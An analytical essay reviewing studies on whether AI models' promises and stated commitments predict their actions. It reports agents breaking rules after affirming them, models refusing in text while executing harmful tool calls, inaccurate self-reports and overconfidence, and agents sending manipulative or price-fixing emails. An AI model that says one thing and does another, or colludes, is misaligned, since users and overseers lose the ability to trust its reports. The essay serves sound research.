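Bayes' rule gives the exact condition. Let W be a particular wording, such as a promise that contains the word "definitely". The chances that the assistant keeps or breaks a promise worded this way are

P(kept | W) = P(W | kept) × P(kept) / P(W)

P(broken | W) = P(W | broken) × P(broken) / P(W)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(W):

P(kept | W) / P(broken | W) = [P(W | kept) / P(W | broken)] × [P(kept) / P(broken)]

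The last term is the odds that the promise will be kept, based on the assistant's record before considering the wording. The term before it, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the wording is among kept promises as among broken ones.

Suppose an assistant keeps 80% of its promises, so the odds that it will keep any given promise are 4 to 1. If "definitely" appears in 30% of both kept and broken promises, the odds for a promise containing the word are still 4 to 1. But if it appears in only 10% of broken promises, it is three times as common in kept ones, and the odds rise to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the assistant will keep the promise.

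If an assistant uses the same phrase in every promise, the phrase can't help the user predict which promises the assistant will keep. The user may still be right to trust a promise, but only because the assistant usually keeps its promises.

### Strong commitments from every model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came close to this extreme case. They studied whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its instructions and notes. Before each task, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, had it choose from a list of options, and challenged its choice.

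A separate model rated the agent's opening statement from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment) and checked whether the agent's final choice complied. In all 5,760 runs, the statement scored 4 or 5. The table covers the standard setup, with 480 runs per model.

| Model | Statements scored 4 or 5 | Average score | Runs that later broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.90 | 6.2% |
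| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 4.98 | 2.9% |

GLM followed the rules in 93.8% of runs, so the odds that it would comply were about 15 to 1. It made a strong commitment before every run, whether or not it then complied, so the commitment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change those odds. Someone who trusted GLM's statement would usually have been right, but would have been right just as often by assuming compliance without reading it.

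Kang and colleagues told some agents that they were strict about rules and gave them three memories of refusing to cut corners. This raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1%, but its statements passed, with scores of at least 4, both with and without these additions.

The results don't rule out that slightly weaker commitments predict rule-breaking. GLM's average of 4.90 means that about one statement in ten scored 4 instead of 5, and GLM broke the rules in about one run in 16. If those were largely the same runs, a score of 4 would be a useful warning. Kang and colleagues treat the two scores as one category, so their results don't show whether the runs overlapped. The higher a model's average score, the less often it broke the rules, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a more specific question, which they didn't test, might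 have better distinguished the runs that broke the rules from those that didn't.

### Whether readers can tell from the text

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin tested whether people could tell from an assistant's text if it had followed the requested method. Ten volunteers without special expertise read the text from 29 items and classified each as real, partial or false compliance. One volunteer had information about the tool calls, so Shin left that person out of the main result.

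The assistant complied almost fully in 15 of the 29 items. Most of the nine remaining readers recognised none of those 15. The readers also barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.13).

A score of zero is surprisingly low, because if the readers had guessed at random and Shin had taken the most popular answer, they would have recognised about five of the 15 honest sessions. They may have leaned towards suspicion. A reader who distrusted every session would also score zero here, while catching every dishonest session. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "complied" is evidence of compliance only if readers give it more often when the assistant complied than when it didn't. The score of zero covers only the sessions in which it complied.

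Six language models judged the same items. They typically scored 40% to 53%, and the best result was 60%. These scores are faint evidence at most that the text contains information about whether a promise was kept. Shin compares them with 33%, the score from guessing at random among three labels. That baseline is too low, because always answering "complied" would have been right on 15 of the 29 items, or 52%. Most of the typical range is below 52%, and the best result beats it by only about two items. Software that read the tool-call logs was right at least 95% of the time.

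The test also differs from the programmer's problem because the readers saw text from past sessions, while the programmer has to judge the promise before the work is done.

### What the two theorems establish

Shin also offers two theorems, one meant to show that a gap between words and conduct is inevitable and the other that nobody can detect the gap from text.

The first theorem concerns a model whose training rewards only its text, while its users care about what it does. If the same text can accompany different actions, those actions all get the same reward. For example, a model that writes "I'll read each file" and reads all 50 gets the same reward as one that writes this and reads none. This part of the argument is sound, and it explains how such training could leave a gap between what a model promises and what it does.

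Shin concludes that on average there must be a gap, but the last step of the proof adds the premise that the model will favour whatever action takes the least effort. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the reward. By the same reasoning, a model that always does what it says can also earn the highest reward. The theorem also doesn't cover training where the reward depends on more than the text, such as whether the model's code passes its tests. Shin accepts that rewards based on tool-call logs fall outside it.

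The second theorem uses a standard result called the data processing inequality. Let B be what the assistant did, Y its text, and f(Y) a reader's verdict based only on that text. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if it reveals nothing. The inequality is

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

No reader, including any future model, can get more out of the text than it contains. But this is true whether the text contains a great deal about the assistant's conduct or nothing at all.

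To reach zero, Shin considers only the part of the conduct that the text doesn't predict, called the residual:

D = B − E[B | Y]

E[B | Y] is the assistant's average conduct in sessions with the same text. For a promise, this is how often the assistant keeps promises worded that way, which is what the user wants to know. The theorem places no limit on how much this average varies with the wording. It concerns the part of the assistant's conduct that the text doesn't predict, and it is almost true by definition that a reader can't work that part out from the text.

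Even for the residual, the proof also requires D to have the same distribution whatever the text says. As an invented example, let B be 1 if the assistant keeps a promise and 0 if it breaks it. Suppose it keeps 90% of promises that begin "I will" and 50% of those that begin "I'll try".

| Wording | E[B given Y] | D if kept | D if broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will" | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| "I'll try" | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

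The residuals differ because the wording is informative, so the assumption fails. For promises that are either kept or broken, the assumption holds only if every wording has the same success rate or the wording completely determines the outcome. Except in that second case, the proof assumes that wording is unrelated to whether the assistant will keep its promise.

It therefore takes experiments to find out whether an assistant's wording is informative, and sometimes it is. In the *AgentSWE* benchmark, admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success. These were reports of finished work rather than promises, but they show that what an assistant says can be evidence of what it does.

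### Why words and conduct can come apart

The best-established reason is that a model can write a promise without making the tool call that would carry it out. In the empty promises that Tang and colleagues studied, the assistant makes no tool call, and its reply relies on an ability the assistant doesn't have.

A model can also say it won't do something and do it in the same reply. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that can call tools, examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, according to a language model that judged the replies, the model carried out a harmful action while its text refused or objected. The rate was 50.4% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so the test couldn't measure a rate for them. The wide differences between models suggest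 that training can largely remove this fault, although the test didn't compare training methods.

Another explanation is that training rewards agreeable text, an idea that also underlies Shin's first theorem. People who rate replies may prefer "Yes, I'll read each file individually" to "I'll probably take a shortcut", regardless of what the model then does. Shin's experiments didn't test this explanation.

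Promises may also be conventions that models pick up from human writing. When someone reports a fault at work, the usual reply is something like "I'll look into it". A model trained on such exchanges can learn when to give that reply without learning to investigate the fault afterwards. No study appears to have tested this directly, for example by varying how often promises occur in the training text.

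Models' descriptions of themselves provide related evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six labs to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They compared these predictions with the models' measured behaviour across nine tests, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
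|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did, so the models seem to have been describing how AI assistants generally behave. Their answers were also biased in their own favour, putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

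Predicting "I would rarely do that" differs from promising a specific action. But if promises come from the same source as these predictions, their wording would reflect what assistants typically say more than what a particular assistant will do. The flattery in these predictions fits the idea that training rewards agreeable text, although a model could equally have learned it from how people describe themselves.

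### Whether some wordings are safer than others

No study appears to have compared how often AI assistants keep specific promises and vague ones, or firm promises and hedged ones. Studies also don't appear to have compared conditional promises, such as "I'll fix the parser if the tests fail", with unconditional ones. A specific promise is easier to check, but that doesn't make the assistant more likely to keep it.

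Research on people gives some reason to expect wording to matter. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a high-stakes television game show in which contestants who made explicit, unconditional statements cooperated more than those who made conditional or implicit ones. It also cites an experiment in which observers could tell promises from empty talk but couldn't reliably tell which promises the speakers would keep.

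The researchers' own data came from 42 people who played a repeated game against AI agents and could talk before each choice. Announcing cooperation was the norm, at 96% of stated decisions, but the players defected after 27.6% of those announcements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the statements scored 0.55 at separating cooperation from defection, while language models that saw only the players' earlier decisions scored 0.80.

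Adding the conversation made those models predict too often that players would keep their word. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 95% in rounds where the player kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% in rounds where the player broke it. When players announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models estimated a 69% chance that they would follow through, but they did so 40% of the time. A language model asked to predict from a transcript whether an assistant will keep a promise may well make the same mistake.

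The best evidence that the text around an AI agent's promise can help indicate whether it will be kept comes from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026). In this study, agents ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and emailed one another. The researchers found 525 promises to send money or goods that they could check against the simulator's records. They separated promises in neutral emails from those in emails that contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices.

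| Type of email | Promises | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| False, manipulative, threatening or collusive | 58 | 56.9% |
| Neutral | 467 | 31.5% |

Agents kept their promises more often when they made them in dishonest or anticompetitive emails. These rates imply that agents kept about 180 of the 525 promises. About 18% of the kept promises came in such emails, compared with 7% of the unkept ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. Learning that a promise came in such an email should raise the odds that the agent will send what it promised from about 0.5 to 1.3.

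Agents may have had a stronger incentive to complete a transfer when it was part of a deal they were seeking, such as a price-fixing agreement. Li and colleagues don't establish the reason, and the sample of 58 is small, but all four models with enough promises to compare showed the same pattern. The 31.5% probably overstates how many neutral promises agents broke, because the promises included offers of money or goods, and an agent had nothing left to do if the other side turned its offer down.

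That study linked promise-keeping to the kind of message an agent sent, not to how it phrased the promise. Among messages of the same kind, phrasing can easily mislead. In the apology experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 agent wrote only that it wanted to rebuild trust and then cooperated, while a Claude agent proposed a specific cooperative move and then defected. These hand-picked examples show that a specific message doesn't guarantee cooperation, but they don't show whether specific or vague messages are more reliable in general.

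A clearly favourable or critical tone can also help predict what an agent will do. In *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026), an agent managed two traders in a simulated firm, reviewing them and dividing money between them in the same step. It cut the trader's money in 24 of the 29 cases when its review was critical, but in only 66 of the 195 when it was favourable. These 224 reviews were only about a fifth of the total. Most of the rest were neither clearly favourable nor clearly critical, so their tone did not indicate whether the agent would cut the trader's money.

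Hedges would be useful if assistants hedged more about the tasks they go on to fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success on coding tasks before, during and after the work, and were consistently too optimistic. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on only 35% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent wrote any code and 78% partway through. This is a reason to discount such estimates, although they can still help to rank tasks if they are lower for the harder ones.

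If researchers found that assistants keep specific promises more often, asking for specific promises still might not lead assistants to keep more of them, because assistants might be more specific about easy jobs. In that case, the wording would help a user predict the outcome, but telling an assistant to sound specific about a hard job would not make it more likely to do the job.

### Whether a promise in the context makes the action likelier

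A promise could influence what the assistant does even if its wording doesn't help predict whether it will be kept, because the model reads its earlier messages before it acts. A direct test would be to run the same session with and without the sentence "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor" and count how often the assistant fixes the parser in each case. No study appears to have done this.

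In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran the experiment closest to this question. An agent built on Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions that required searching for evidence, ten times each. At the third step, the researchers added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, a neutral passage of the same length, or nothing. They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question.

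| Text added at the third step | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral passage. But the neutral passage had itself increased variation, and the difference between adding the instruction and adding nothing was not statistically significant after correction. The agent's answers were no more accurate. The experiment didn't measure whether the agent followed the strategy it had chosen in each run, and it involved no promise to anyone.

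A sentence added to a model's reasoning can strongly affect its next action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

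A sentence such as "I'll open the parser now" may therefore make the model more likely to open the parser next. But the added sentence came directly before the choice and told the model which move was right. A promise made before a long refactor is much further back in the text when the model has to act on it.

The rule-following memories that Kang and colleagues gave their agents more closely resemble an old commitment in the notes. The memories clearly helped Gemma but made no detectable difference to GLM or DeepSeek. In every run, the agent had also stated its commitment earlier in the same conversation, so the study can't show whether stating it had any effect.

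### Predicting the action from inside the model

If the words are a poor guide, the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, might be a better one. Okcu and colleagues used them to estimate how much gpt-oss-20b valued each square it could move to, and then predicted its next move. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four possible directions.

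A simpler method worked better: the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it choose. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make, and in the last quarter 0.92. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. At least in this setting, the model usually stated its next move after its preference had settled. This was true in nearly all of the 753 decisions where it stated its choice in the reasoning, and the preference typically settled about 500 tokens before the statement.

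The researchers could estimate fairly well from the model's activations how settled its decision was. But when they edited the activations to steer it towards a particular move, they succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random edit. The model also didn't always act on facts it had stated. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

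All of these predictions concern a move the model was about to make, and such signals can quickly stop being predictive. In the simulated firm, the traders' private notes helped predict whether they would withhold useful information in the same round, but not in the next.

It is even harder to predict whether an assistant will keep a deferred promise. When an assistant says it will fix the date parser after the refactor, it has not yet read the test results, error messages and new requests that will be in its context when the refactor ends. What it does then will depend partly on that text, so even a perfect reading of its activations when it made the promise would miss those influences. No study appears to have tried to predict from a model's activations whether it will keep a deferred promise.
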